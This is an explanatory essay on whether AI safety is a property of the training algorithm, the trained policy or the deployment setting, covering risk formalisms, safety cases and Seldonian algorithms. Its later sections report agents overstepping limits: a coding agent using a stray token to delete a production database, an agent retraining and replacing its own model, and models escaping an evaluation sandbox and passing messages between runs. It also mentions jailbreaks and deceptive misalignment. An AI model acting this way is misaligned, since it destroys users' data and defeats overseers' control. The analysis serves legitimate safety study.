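# Is Safety a Property of the Learning Algorithm, the Trained Policy or the Deployment Environment?

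## The algorithm, the policy and the environment

A claim that an AI system is safe can refer to the method used to train it, the trained model, or the setting in which the model runs. In practice, one of these can be safe when another is not. For example, a careful training method can still produce a model that gives out dangerous instructions, and an operator can deploy that model where nobody can ask it for any. Engineers, regulators and machine learning researchers disagree about which of the three a safety claim should concern, and their answer affects what they test, certify and study.

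The terms used to distinguish the algorithm, the policy and the environment come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error.

### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. At each step the environment is in some state. The agent takes an action, the state changes, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. A policy is a function that gives the probability of each possible action in each state. Training aims to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time.

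*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the room's temperature, and the two actions are turning the heater on and turning it off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches the heater at random and the temperature swings wildly. After many rounds of trial and error, it settles on a sensible policy, such as "on below 70, off otherwise".

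Even this small device has a learning algorithm (the trial and error), a trained policy (the rule it ends with) and an environment (the room, with its heater and its draughts). After training, the temperature depends on the policy and the environment together. The probability of any particular course of events is the chance of the starting state, times the chance that the policy picks each action, times the chance that the environment responds to each action as it did. The learning algorithm does not appear in that product, so it matters only through the policy it produces, unless the learning happens in a real room with people in it, who are then exposed to the wild temperature swings during training.

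Suppose someone now moves the trained thermostat to a room with an old iron radiator, which stays hot after the power goes off and adds another three degrees. The rule hasn't changed, so the heater still goes off at 70, but the room climbs to 73 and the thermostat misses a target it used to hit. Lambert notes in passing that whether this policy is good depends on the dynamics of the environment.

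The same terms apply to larger systems. A learning algorithm is the whole procedure that turns data and a training signal into a trained policy, including the choice of data and reward as well as the optimisation. A trained policy is the fixed result, which maps what an agent observes to what it does. The deployment environment is everything the policy acts on or through once it is in use.

### The same chain in a language model

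A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network, determine how likely each next token is. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes this in reinforcement learning terms, where the state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, an action is a token, and the policy is the model's distribution over outputs. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats users' replies in a dialogue as the dynamics of the environment, because each reply moves the conversation into a new state.

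| Term | Thermostat | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | Trial and error over many rounds | Pretraining and all later training |
| State | Temperature of the room | Prompt and text so far |
| Action | Heater on or off | Next token, or a whole reply |
| Policy | "On below 70, off otherwise" | Weights with their sampling settings |
| Reward | 1 if within two degrees, otherwise 0 | Score for a reply, during training |
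| Environment | Room, heater, weather | Users, tools, filters, other software |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) divides the development of a language model into six stages, the first three of which belong to the learning algorithm. Developers first collect and clean the data. They then pretrain the model on billions or trillions of examples, which gives it broad knowledge. In post-training they refine it, partly by having it imitate chosen examples and partly by reinforcement learning. A common form of reinforcement learning uses human feedback. People compare the model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and training then pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The remaining stages are the integration of the model into a product, its deployment, and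 monitoring and updates afterwards. Updates can involve more training, so the policy may change after deployment.

Lambert lists ways in which the thermostat analogy is imperfect. The thermostat starts from nothing, whereas reinforcement learning on a language model starts from a pretrained network, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from it. Much of what the final policy does therefore comes from pretraining. The second difference, which bears more directly on safety, is that standard training from human feedback has no state transitions. The prompt comes from a dataset, the model answers, the reward model scores the answer, and the episode ends, so nothing the model writes affects the next prompt. In deployment, a user may reply to the answer, or a tool may carry out a command that deletes a file. This form of training leaves out those dynamics, though developers can also train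 over several turns.

Between the model and the world there is usually a layer of software. A model by itself, as *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) points out, does not run a continuing loop of action and observation, and so is not yet an agent. Something has to send it a prompt, carry out the action it proposes, feed back the result and repeat. The usual name for that something is the harness. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, gives four conditions that a harness must meet while a task is running:

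- it keeps up the loop of reasoning, action and observation;
- it gives the model tools with which to perceive and change an external environment;
- it decides what enters and leaves the text that the model has in view;
- it has at least one control, such as a limit or a check, that does not rely on the model's obedience.

Claude Code, a programming tool from Anthropic, is a harness in this sense, and Claude is the model inside it. The harness greatly affects the model's behaviour. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* reviews evidence that changing the harness alters what the same model can do.

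A system is the policy together with the parts of its environment that someone designs and is responsible for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. The person using ChatGPT is part of the deployment environment but not part of the system.

### Where the borders blur

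Some components are hard to place, such as the system prompt, a standing instruction that the operator puts in front of every conversation. Anyone with access can edit it in a minute, yet it can change behaviour as much as training does. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an outdated instruction in the system prompt rather than the underlying language model, as The Decoder reported in *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The Grok team traced the instruction's return to a code update on July 7, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. If that account is right, nobody had changed the weights, and a test of the model without the faulty prompt would have missed the problem. The weights may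 still have contributed, because the instruction led the bot to mirror the tone of the posts around it, and a differently trained model might have declined to mirror extremist ones.

Developers can also move an instruction from the prompt into the model's weights. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes a way to do this. A "student" model answers without the instruction, and training pulls its answers towards what a "teacher" model given the instruction would have written. Afterwards the student behaves as if it had the instruction. The two placements are not quite equivalent, however. *When Context Returns* (2026) found that putting the original text back in the prompt can make a model trained in this way perform worse.

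Most content filters, which block harmful inputs or outputs, are separate programs, so they seem easier to classify. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, describes monitors that read the model's internal activations, the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer. Such a monitor is outside the policy but depends on that model's particular weights.

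A workable way to separate the policy from the environment is to imagine copying the weights and sampling settings to another machine. A habit of refusing certain requests, if the model learned it in post-training, is copied with the weights and belongs to the policy. The system prompt and the filter are not copied, so they belong to the environment. Sampling settings are harder to classify. They include the temperature, which controls how often the model picks a less likely token. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) counts these settings as part of the harness, but a policy is a set of probabilities over actions, and temperature changes those probabilities, which is a good reason to count them with the policy. The choice matters little as long as whoever makes a safety claim states the settings it covers.

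### Kinds of trouble

Safety engineers distinguish between harm, hazard and failure. A harm is an injury or loss that actually happens, a hazard is a situation that could lead to one, and a failure is a part or a person not doing what they should. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, use the example of a syringe pump, which feeds a drug to a patient at a set rate. A valve that sticks is a failure. If the pump then delivers the drug at the wrong rate, that is a hazard, and harm occurs only if the patient suffers as a result. OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* similarly uses "incidents" for actual harms from AI and "hazards" for potential ones.

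A hazard can arise without any failure. McDermid and colleagues describe how engineers of self-driving cars came to study the "safety of the intended function", or whether a machine is safe when everything in it works as designed. The question also applies well to language models, because a model that accurately answers a chemistry question for a person who wants to poison someone has not malfunctioned in any ordinary sense.

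That case is one of misuse, in which a person uses an AI system to cause harm. Misalignment is a policy's pursuit of ends its developers did not intend. Shah and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the adversary is the user or the AI system. Their example of misuse is a hacker who gets help with an attack on critical infrastructure. For misalignment, they imagine a system that confidently gives answers that withstand human scrutiny, although it has the information that they are wrong. They distinguish both from mistakes, as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. They also set apart structural risks, which arise among many people, organisations and AI systems with no single one at fault. Real cases can mix these. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help smuggle out its own weights.

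The distinction matters because solving one problem may not solve the other. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that even a highly capable AI aligned with human goals would leave a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. They also argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk, though alignment does not have to do so in principle. An aligned model may therefore still be unsafe because of what its users do with it.

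### Upstream and downstream

The question of where safety belongs became pressing when two professions with different approaches to safety began to work on the same technology. McDermid and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, call the older approach "downstream" safety. It dates from about 1950 and arose from the risks of space flight and military equipment. It judges a product in its context of use. For a self-driving car, that context is the operational design domain, the stated range of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the car is meant to work.

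Their example is a humanoid robot. In a care home it may work close to frail people who move unpredictably, so the controls include a limit on the force it can apply when it touches someone, and great care over the integrity of its control software. In a factory, the people at risk from the same robot are likely to be the maintenance staff. The most important control there may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work and switch it back on from a safe distance. Force limits would also help protect a technician, but an engineer who knew only the robot, and not where it would be used, could not tell which control to put first.

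McDermid and colleagues use "upstream" safety to mean the newer work on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. This work grew rapidly after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. It studies what a model can do, largely apart from any particular use. Google DeepMind's framework, for instance, set thresholds for a model's abilities in autonomy, biosecurity, cyberattack and machine learning research, and called for added protections once a model reached them. A downstream engineer would not class these abilities as hazards or failures. McDermid and colleagues say that an ability to act autonomously might be used to make pictures of cats or to search for signs of cancer, and that on the downstream view nobody can assess its risk or benefit outside an application.

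The two traditions also differ in what they count as good evidence. Downstream engineers may aim for at most one unsafe failure per million operations. Tests of language models have found that jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, succeed in tens of percent of attempts. McDermid and colleagues call this a very long way from acceptable, but then question that judgement because what counts as acceptable also depends on how the model is used.

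The downstream view is clearly right about the robot, where somebody chose the care home and can inspect it. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which thousands of businesses may build into products its developer has never heard of. McDermid and colleagues concede that a focus on capabilities is unsurprising given how general the technology is. Some people who accept that context matters still don't want to leave safety to it. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised for the US National Science Foundation, records a consensus that safety depends on context. For example, a robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of a person who needs assistance. The report also calls for making safety a "first-class design objective" of learning algorithms, which means working on it before there is a model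 to test or a place to deploy it.

There are three rival answers. The algorithm answer is that safety belongs to the training procedure, which is safe if it reliably produces policies that stay within stated limits. The policy answer is that safety belongs to the trained model, whose dispositions and abilities make it safe or unsafe wherever it runs. The environment answer is that safety belongs to the arrangement of permissions, filters, people and physical surroundings in which the model acts, and not to the model itself.

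## How to state a safety claim exactly

The algorithm, policy and environment answers are easier to compare when each is written as a claim about the same quantity. The scheme below is a reconstruction, since people who argue about where safety belongs rarely state their positions this way, but its parts are standard in reinforcement learning and learning theory.

### Risk depends on a pair

Run a policy π in an environment E and record everything that happens: the starting state, the first action, the state that follows, and so on. That record is a history. Chance plays a part in both the policy and the environment, so the same pair can produce many histories, some likelier than others. Now choose a failure set F, the states or outcomes that must not occur, or must occur only rarely. The risk of the pair is

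R(π, E) = the probability that a history of π in E enters F.

A safety claim depends heavily on what F includes. *Science of Safe AI* lists concrete choices, such as a small drone hitting the ceiling or a self-driving car exceeding the speed limit. It also lists "avoiding harm", which nobody can measure until someone decides which harms count.

Participants in the workshop behind that report also thought that a model that makes a correct prediction for the wrong reasons should count as unsafe. R can't express this directly, because two policies that respond identically to every input produce the same histories with the same probabilities, and so carry the same risk, even if their reasons differ. Bad reasons raise the risk only in an environment where they lead to bad outputs, so it matters which environments a claim covers.

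A claim also needs a unit of exposure. A risk of 1 in 10,000 per task sounds small, but a company that runs 10,000 independent tasks a month has about a 63% chance of at least one failure each month.

### Policy, environment and algorithm claims

Let ε be the highest risk that the people responsible will accept.

A policy claim holds one policy fixed and covers every environment in a stated class: R(π, E) ≤ ε for every E in the class. A developer who publishes a model's weights and calls the model safe needs a claim of this form, because other people will choose where to run it.

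An environment claim fixes one environment E and covers every policy in a stated class: R(π, E) ≤ ε for every π in the class. This suits an operator who expects to swap in a new model every few months. Engineers who build safety filters, which replace an unsafe proposed action with a safe one, usually want this kind of claim.

An algorithm claim concerns a training procedure that someone could run again. The procedure L takes in data D, which is partly a matter of luck, and produces a policy L(D). The claim is that the policy will be acceptable with probability at least 1 − δ over the data:

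Pr[ R(L(D), E) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Here ε limits how often an acceptable policy may fail, and δ limits how often training may produce an unacceptable policy. Seldonian algorithms are learning methods that aim for guarantees of this kind. Because the formula still contains E, even someone who thinks that safety belongs to the algorithm has to name the environment, or class of environments, in which the resulting policy should be acceptable.

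A single operator with one model and one setting needs only R(π, E) ≤ ε for that pair, which is a much weaker claim than any of these. The general claims are worth the extra evidence when someone doesn't know or can't control either the model or the setting.

### Two agents in two settings

An invented example shows how the claims differ. A company wants to use a coding agent and will accept lost files in at most 2 out of 10,000 tasks. A task counts as a failure if the agent wrongly deletes a file and the file is still missing a day later.

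Agent P wrongly deletes files in 1 task per 1,000 and never asks for approval. Agent Q attempts a wrong deletion in 1 task per 100 but always asks first.

In setting A, the software approves every request automatically, and backups restore 99% of wrongly deleted files within the day. Setting B has no backups, but a human reviews each request and stops 99% of the bad ones.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
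|---|---|---|
| Agent P | 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| Agent Q | 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 | 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 |

The limit is 0.0002. P is ten times safer than Q in setting A, but Q is ten times safer than P in setting B because P never sends the reviewer anything to stop. A claim about which agent is safer therefore has to name the setting.

Policy Q passes for the class of settings A and B, but policy P fails because its risk in B is five times the limit. Setting A passes as an environment for the class of policies P and Q, but setting B fails because P exceeds the limit there.

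Suppose a training method yields Q in 97% of runs and P in the other 3%. Only Q is acceptable in setting B, so the method passes there at δ = 0.05 but would fail at δ = 0.01. If the developer gets P, the claim about the algorithm is still true even though the policy is five times over the limit. A developer who trains once and sends the same weights to every customer faces a 3% chance that all of them get P, which is different from 3% of them getting it.

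These passes depend on which settings the class includes and how reliably Q asks before a wrong deletion. In a setting C with automatic approval and no backups, Q's risk is 0.01, fifty times the limit, so Q no longer passes if the class includes C. If Q asks before only a fraction q of its wrong deletions, its risk in B is 0.01 × (1 − 0.99q). This stays within the limit only if q is at least about 99%, so failing to ask before even one in fifty wrong deletions would put Q over the limit.

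Mistakes are less risky in setting A. The risk of any policy there is its rate of wrong deletions divided by 100, so every policy that wrongly deletes files in up to 2% of tasks is acceptable in A. This result can also be combined with a claim about the algorithm. If a training method keeps wrong deletions below 2% in at least 95% of runs, then at least 95% of runs produce an agent that is acceptable in A, even if little else is known about it.

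All of this assumes that the agent can't damage the backups, and a real case shows why that assumption needs checking. In April 2026 a coding agent working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, ran into a credential problem in a staging environment, a copy of a system for trying out changes. As Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, a file unrelated to the agent's task contained an access token for PocketOS's cloud hosting. The agent used this token to delete a volume of stored data that included the live production database. The backups were stored close by. Mistakes in a staging environment should do little harm, but the token gave the agent access to the company's live systems.

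It also matters whether a claim holds for every environment in a class or only on average. Suppose 90% of customers use setting A and 10% use setting B. P's average risk is then about 0.00011, well within the limit, but customers in B face a risk of 0.001. A developer could truthfully report the average, and those customers would still have good reason to complain.

### Is safety intrinsic or relational?

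An intrinsic property, such as shape, depends only on the thing that has it. A relational or extrinsic property, such as being the tallest person in the room, also depends on other things. Risk is relational, because P's risk is a hundred times higher in setting B than in setting A, even though P is the same in both.

But someone who gives the policy answer could reply that safety is more like fragility. A vase in a padded box is still fragile, because fragility is a disposition, a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a glass vase seems to be fragile because of its atomic structure. A model might likewise be safe because of its weights, even when people deploy it carelessly.

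Philosophers disagree about whether every disposition is intrinsic in this way. Seungbae Park lists Mark Johnston, George Molnar and David Lewis among those who think so. Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that some dispositions are extrinsic. One of her examples is vulnerability. A town becomes more vulnerable when its allies withdraw their troops, though nothing inside the town has changed. Another is a key's power to open a particular door, which the key loses when somebody changes the lock. Park replies that both McKitrick's definition of an extrinsic disposition and her examples fail.

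It matters little for safety claims which side is right, because both can agree on the facts about the key. Whether it opens the front door depends on the lock that is there now, but whether it opens locks of a certain shape depends only on the key. Similarly, "safe wherever customers now use it" depends on where customers use the policy, so it can stop being true overnight without any change to the weights. "Risk at most ε in every environment that fits this description" depends only on the policy, so it is true of every exact copy.

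A claim about a policy can therefore describe an intrinsic property, so it isn't simply a confusion to say that safety belongs to the trained policy. But the claim still depends on surroundings through its description of the class of environments it covers, and somebody has to check that the real setting fits that description.

It can also be impossible to divide the credit for safety between a policy and its environment. In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), Lewis follows C. B. Martin in pointing out that dispositions can come in pairs, where two things respond to each other's presence and jointly produce the result. Agent Q and the reviewer are such a pair. Removing either the reviewer or Q's habit of asking raises the risk in setting B from 0.0001 to 0.01, so it makes no sense to attribute most of the safety to one of them.

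Writers with an engineering outlook often put the relational view more strongly. Crawford (2023) says that safety belongs to a technology as embedded in a social system, including its law and culture, and is not inherent in the technology. *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, a monograph from the University of York, treats safety as a property of a whole system. These statements are right as descriptions of risk, but claims about a trained policy are still useful because a developer who can't choose where a model will run has good reason to want one whose risk stays low across a wide class of settings.

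### Describing the class of environments

An operational design domain, such as the range of roads and weather for a self-driving car, is a description of this kind. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Austin Long (2026) explains that engineers argue for safety only within such a domain because they aren't much interested in contrived situations they never meant the system to face.

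For agent Q, the operational design domain might require that either a reviewer reads every deletion request or backups exist in storage that the agent's credentials can't reach. This includes settings A and B and excludes C, but stating the requirement doesn't keep Q out of C. If a fraction x of Q's tasks ends up in C and the rest in A or B, the overall risk is 0.0001 × (1 − x) + 0.01x, which stays within the limit only while x is below about 1%. The company therefore needs evidence about how often Q leaves its domain as well as how it behaves inside it.

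Long adds that safety arguments usually concern harm from intended use, as opposed to adversarial use. That is a large omission for a language model whose users include people trying to break its safeguards. In the scheme, an attacker is part of the environment and chooses inputs that exploit the policy's weaknesses. A low average risk among ordinary users is therefore little evidence of low risk under attack. A safety claim that covers attacks needs a threat model, which describes who might attack and what they can do. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* requires a meaningful safety claim to specify at least the system, its intended use, the threat model and the assumptions.

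Context also appears in definitions of a safety case, the structured argument that developers in many industries make before they put something dangerous into service. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the purpose of a safety case as showing that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety cases* refers to "a particular training or deployment context". Including training matters because a training run can do harm before there is a finished policy, as with the thermostat's early temperature swings. An algorithm claim in the form above covers only the final policy, so harm during training needs a separate failure set and limit.

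### Safety properties in computer science

In computer science, "safety property" has a narrower, more exact meaning. In 1977, Leslie Lamport distinguished safety, which means that something bad never happens, from liveness, which means that something good eventually does. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider later defined both formally. They treat a property as a set of permitted execution histories, and a program has the property if every history it can produce is in the set. The property is a safety property if every forbidden history goes wrong at a definite point, after which no continuation can correct it.

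"The agent never wrongly deletes a file" is a safety property, because it is violated the moment the agent wrongly deletes one. "Every wrongly deleted file eventually comes back" is not a safety property, since a file that has been missing for a year could still come back tomorrow. Adding a deadline, as in "Every wrongly deleted file comes back within a day", makes it a safety property, because the claim is violated once a file has been missing for more than a day. The example with P and Q has a deadline because without one, nobody watching the system could ever be certain that a failure had occurred.

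This definition supports the relational view in one respect because safety properties apply to histories, and an agent has no history until it acts in some environment. A programmer who proves that a program has a safety property always assumes something about its inputs, even if only that they can be anything.

A limit such as 2 in 10,000 is not a safety property in this sense, because it restricts the total probability of the forbidden histories, and no single history can violate it. This difference is easy to miss in descriptions of test results. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* gives the hypothetical example of a charity whose AI agent reads donor records and sends emails, and leaks nothing in 10,000 tests. The charity could report that no leak occurred in those tests, that the model passed the test suite, that the system will not leak in deployment, or that it cannot leak. Only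 the last means that every possible history in the environment is permitted. An instruction in the system prompt not to disclose donor details can't establish that, because it influences what the model writes but doesn't remove the model's access to the records or its ability to send emails.

### Assumptions and guarantees

To reason about a system one part at a time, engineers often use assume-guarantee reasoning. They write a contract for each part, stating what behaviour it guarantees if its surroundings meet certain assumptions. They then check that each part's assumptions follow from the other parts' guarantees.

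In setting B, the contract for Q guarantees that Q attempts wrong deletions in at most 1% of tasks and sends a request before each one. It assumes that a refusal blocks the deletion. The contract for the reviewer guarantees that they stop 99% of the bad requests they see, and it assumes that every deletion reaches them as a request. Q's guarantee satisfies that assumption, so the two contracts together give a risk of 0.0001. If P replaces Q, the reviewer's guarantee is still true but useless, because the reviewer sees no requests.

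The two contracts can depend on each other without making the argument circular. Suppose Q follows its contract at each step provided that the approval process has worked properly so far, and the approval process works properly provided that Q has followed its contract so far. At the start neither has broken its contract, and each keeps to its own as long as the other has done so up to that point. Neither can therefore be the first to break its contract, so neither ever does. This argument works only for properties that fail at a definite moment, which computer scientists call safety properties. It doesn't work for a requirement to do something eventually. If two programs must each eventually send a message provided that the other does, both can meet that requirement without ever sending one.

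In practice, the hard part is writing down all the assumptions. The reviewer's 99% probably comes from a trial with requests sent by one particular agent. Another agent might write more persuasive requests or bury a deletion in a long list of harmless changes, and the reviewer would then catch fewer harmful requests. The 99% therefore includes an assumption about the policy, which is easy to miss because the figure appears to describe only the reviewer.

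*Safety Cases* (2024) proposes a related procedure for advanced AI. Developers divide the whole system into subsystems, such as a language model agent together with a classifier that monitors its outputs. They argue that no subsystem is likely to cause an unacceptable outcome by itself, then look for interactions between subsystems that could cause one. This is looser than a proof with contracts, because the developers have to think of the dangerous interactions themselves.

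### Where to draw the system boundary

Each of these methods requires somebody to decide what counts as the system and what counts as its environment. Long calls this drawing the system boundary and treats it as the first step of safety assurance. If the boundary is too narrow, the designer leaves out things they are responsible for, and nobody deals with those risks. For instance, if PocketOS had treated the stray access token as outside its system, its safety argument would have left out the cause of the accident. If the boundary is too wide, the designer has to answer for risks they can't do anything about.

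Long doubts that this approach carries over easily to advanced AI. Long argues that it isn't clear how to apply the methods of safety engineering to such systems, or whether they work at all, because trying to apply them immediately raises difficult scientific questions. Long identifies these with the questions of agent foundations, a field that studies what an agent is and how it relates to the world it acts in.

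One such question concerns embedded agency, in which an agent is part of the environment it reasons about. The usual contrast is with AIXI, an idealised agent that is separate from its environment and exchanges only actions and observations with it. *embedded agency as a lens on llm systems* applies this contrast to language models and is sceptical that anyone can give strong safety assurances for a system that was not designed to be formally verifiable. The formula R(π, E) separates π from E as AIXI does, and it assumes that nothing in E can rewrite π.

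That assumption can fail in ordinary work. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes experiments from September 2026 in which one model powered both a coding agent and an application that translated plain requests into a made-up query language. The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong outputs and asked it to fix the system, without mentioning training. The agent had access to the application's code, the model's weights, and tools for training and deployment. It traced the problem to the shared model, trained the model further, and replaced the original with the new version. Future copies of the agent would then run on the new weights.

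Irregular found that the agents were less likely to propose training when the application's own code offered a clear fix, and those that did propose it often failed to complete the update. But it also showed that such an update could remove a refusal the model had learned, for every service that used the model. A policy claim about the original weights would still be true afterwards, but it would no longer describe the model in use. One repair is to treat the weights as part of the state, so that a history can include changes to them. The claim then covers the starting weights and everything that might alter them, so there is much more to test.

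The boundary can also be uncertain when the weights stay fixed. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated cybersecurity evaluation and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Autio (2026), in *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty*, asks whether the agent in this incident was the weights, one running copy, a copy with its memory and tools, or the whole cluster of communicating copies. Autio thinks the answer matters in practice because it changes what people would try to fix. The copies had used an internal package manager, a tool for distributing software, as a message board to share discoveries between runs that OpenAI had intended to be independent. A claim about the risk of a single run would have depended on that independence. To cover what happened, the claim would have had to include the other runs in the environment or treat all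 the runs as one agent.

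## Guarantees that attach to the learning algorithm

A few learning algorithms come with a proof that they will rarely produce an unsafe policy. The best known are the Seldonian algorithms, and the main account of them is *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, *Science*, 2019). The guarantee is probabilistic because nobody can guarantee in general that machine learning will never lead to undesirable behaviour. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier version of the paper, makes this point.

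### The constraint

A Seldonian algorithm has to satisfy

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

D is the data, a is the learning algorithm, and a(D) is the policy or other trained model it produces from the data. The function g measures undesirable behaviour, and a value above zero means there is too much of it. If g is the policy's risk minus the acceptable risk ε, this is the algorithm claim from the previous section, with the environment left implicit.

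Only the dataset D is random here. With δ = 0.05, if somebody collected many complete datasets and ran the algorithm on each one, at most about 5% of the resulting policies would exceed the limit. The remaining 95% is not the chance that a particular trained policy is safe, because once training is over, that policy either stays within the limit or doesn't. Thomas and colleagues remark that constraints of this form define which algorithms are acceptable, rather than which solutions are. The designer therefore has to satisfy them before any user supplies data.

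This moves responsibility from the user to the designer. Usually, an algorithm maximises a score, and a user who wants to prevent some harm subtracts a penalty for it. The user has to choose the penalty's weight, but the right weight depends on facts about the data that the user rarely has. With a Seldonian algorithm, the user only has to define the harm and choose a value for δ. UMass' *AI Safety*, an overview for general readers, says that when a system misbehaves, people should ask how a better algorithm could have let the user prevent it, rather than what the user did wrong.

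### How the procedure works

Most Seldonian algorithms follow the same steps:

1. Split the data into two parts. One of the regression algorithms in the *Science* article uses 20% for choosing a model and 80% for testing it.
2. Use the first part to choose a single candidate that should perform well and also seems likely to pass the test.
3. Run the safety test. This uses the second part to calculate an upper bound on g for the candidate, by a method that gives too low a bound with probability at most δ.
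4. Return the candidate if the bound is zero or less. Otherwise return "no solution found".

The split matters because a candidate chosen for its performance on some data will tend to look better on that data than it really is. Suppose 20 candidates are all slightly over the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the test results are independent, an algorithm that tested all 20 and returned any that passed would return an unsafe one about 64% of the time.

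An algorithm that always returns "no solution found" trivially satisfies the constraint, so designers also try to make the algorithm return a useful solution as often as possible. Returning no solution only makes sense when doing so is harmless, for example because an existing policy can stay in place. Thomas and colleagues accept that their approach may not work when someone has to make a new decision even if the algorithm finds no solution.

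All of the protection comes from the safety test. The bound would hold even if the candidate were chosen at random or by a saboteur, as long as the test data played no part in the choice. So although the guarantee is about the learning algorithm, it depends on the algorithm testing a trained policy and sometimes not releasing it.

### The safety test in numbers

The strictest version of the test uses Hoeffding's inequality. Take m independent measurements of a loss that always lies between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a failed task and 0 for a successful one. The true mean is then at most

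observed mean + √( ln(1/δ) / 2m )

with probability at least 1 − δ. The inequality needs no other assumption about how the losses vary.

With δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3.0. For 1,000 samples the margin is √(3.0/2,000), or about 0.039. If the limit on the true mean is 0.05, the candidate passes only if its observed mean is 0.011 or less.

| Samples in the safety test | Margin | Highest observed mean that passes |
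|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.050 | 0.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.038 |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 0.046 |

With fewer than 600 samples, a policy can't pass even if none of them is a failure. A policy with a true failure rate of 3% is comfortably within the limit, but it would almost never pass with 1,000 samples, because it would need 11 or fewer failures and would typically have about 30. With 10,000 samples it would almost always pass.

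This caution requires a lot of data, so Thomas and colleagues also describe "quasi-Seldonian" algorithms, which use approximate bounds such as those based on Student's t-test. In an artificial example of predicting job applicants' aptitude, the Hoeffding version needed about 300,000 data points before it returned a solution more often than not. The t-test version needed about 10,000 and still kept its error rate below δ.

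The t-test assumes that the sample mean roughly follows a bell curve, which is a poor assumption when failures are rare. Suppose the limit is 0.5% and a policy fails 1% of the time. It has about a 37% chance of completing 100 tests without a failure. The measurements would then show no variation, so the t-test would put the upper bound at zero, and the policy would pass far more often than δ = 0.05 allows. Thomas and colleagues defend approximate bounds as common in science, including high-risk medical research, but ask designers to state their assumptions.

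### Predicting grades

The first experiment used records of 43,303 students at a university in Brazil. The task was to predict each student's average grade over the first three semesters, on a scale from 0 to 4, from nine entrance exam scores. The harm was a form of unfairness, defined as a difference of more than 0.05 between the average prediction errors for men and for women. The researchers set δ at 0.05 and predicted each student's grade after training on the records of all the other students.

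Three standard methods (linear regression, a neural network and a random forest) overpredicted men's grades and underpredicted women's, with a gap of 0.27 or 0.28 grade points. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm had a gap of 0.03, and a version with an added penalty for unfairness reduced it to 0.01. Both always returned a solution, and their predictions were slightly less accurate overall. An ordinary penalty could also work, but only with the right weight. The gap was 0.04 with a weight of 1 and 0.26 with a weight of 0.1.

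This is good evidence that the method can remove a specified bias from real data. It barely tests δ, because any two of the 43,303 training sets differed by a single student, so the experiment was almost the same as running the algorithm on one dataset. A second experiment on the same records tested δ better. The researchers drew 250 training sets at each of several sizes, predicted whether students would average at least 3.0, and tried five definitions of fairness. In every case, the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms broke the limit in fewer than 5% of trials, though with small training sets they often returned nothing. Two existing algorithms designed for fairness each broke the limit under at least one definition.

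### Dosing insulin

The other main experiment involved reinforcement learning. People with type 1 diabetes often use a calculator to decide how much insulin to inject before a meal:

dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrates in the meal / CR.

Someone has to tune the numbers CF and CR for each person. Too much insulin causes low blood sugar, which can lead to confusion, coma or death, and too little leaves blood sugar high, which does damage over the long term.

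Thomas and colleagues used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials. They simulated one adult who ate three meals a day, of random size and at random times. A hypothetical physician supplied a range for each of two settings, and each day's values were drawn at random from those ranges. The algorithm then used these records to choose one of 27 narrower pairs of ranges or keep the physician's. The constraint was that the prevalence of low blood sugar must not rise, with δ = 0.05.

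With so few candidates, the algorithm could test all of them on the same data, provided each test was stricter. It divided δ by 28 to cover the 27 candidates and the physician's original ranges. It used importance sampling to estimate how each candidate would have done, weighting each past day according to how likely the candidate was to have chosen that day's settings.

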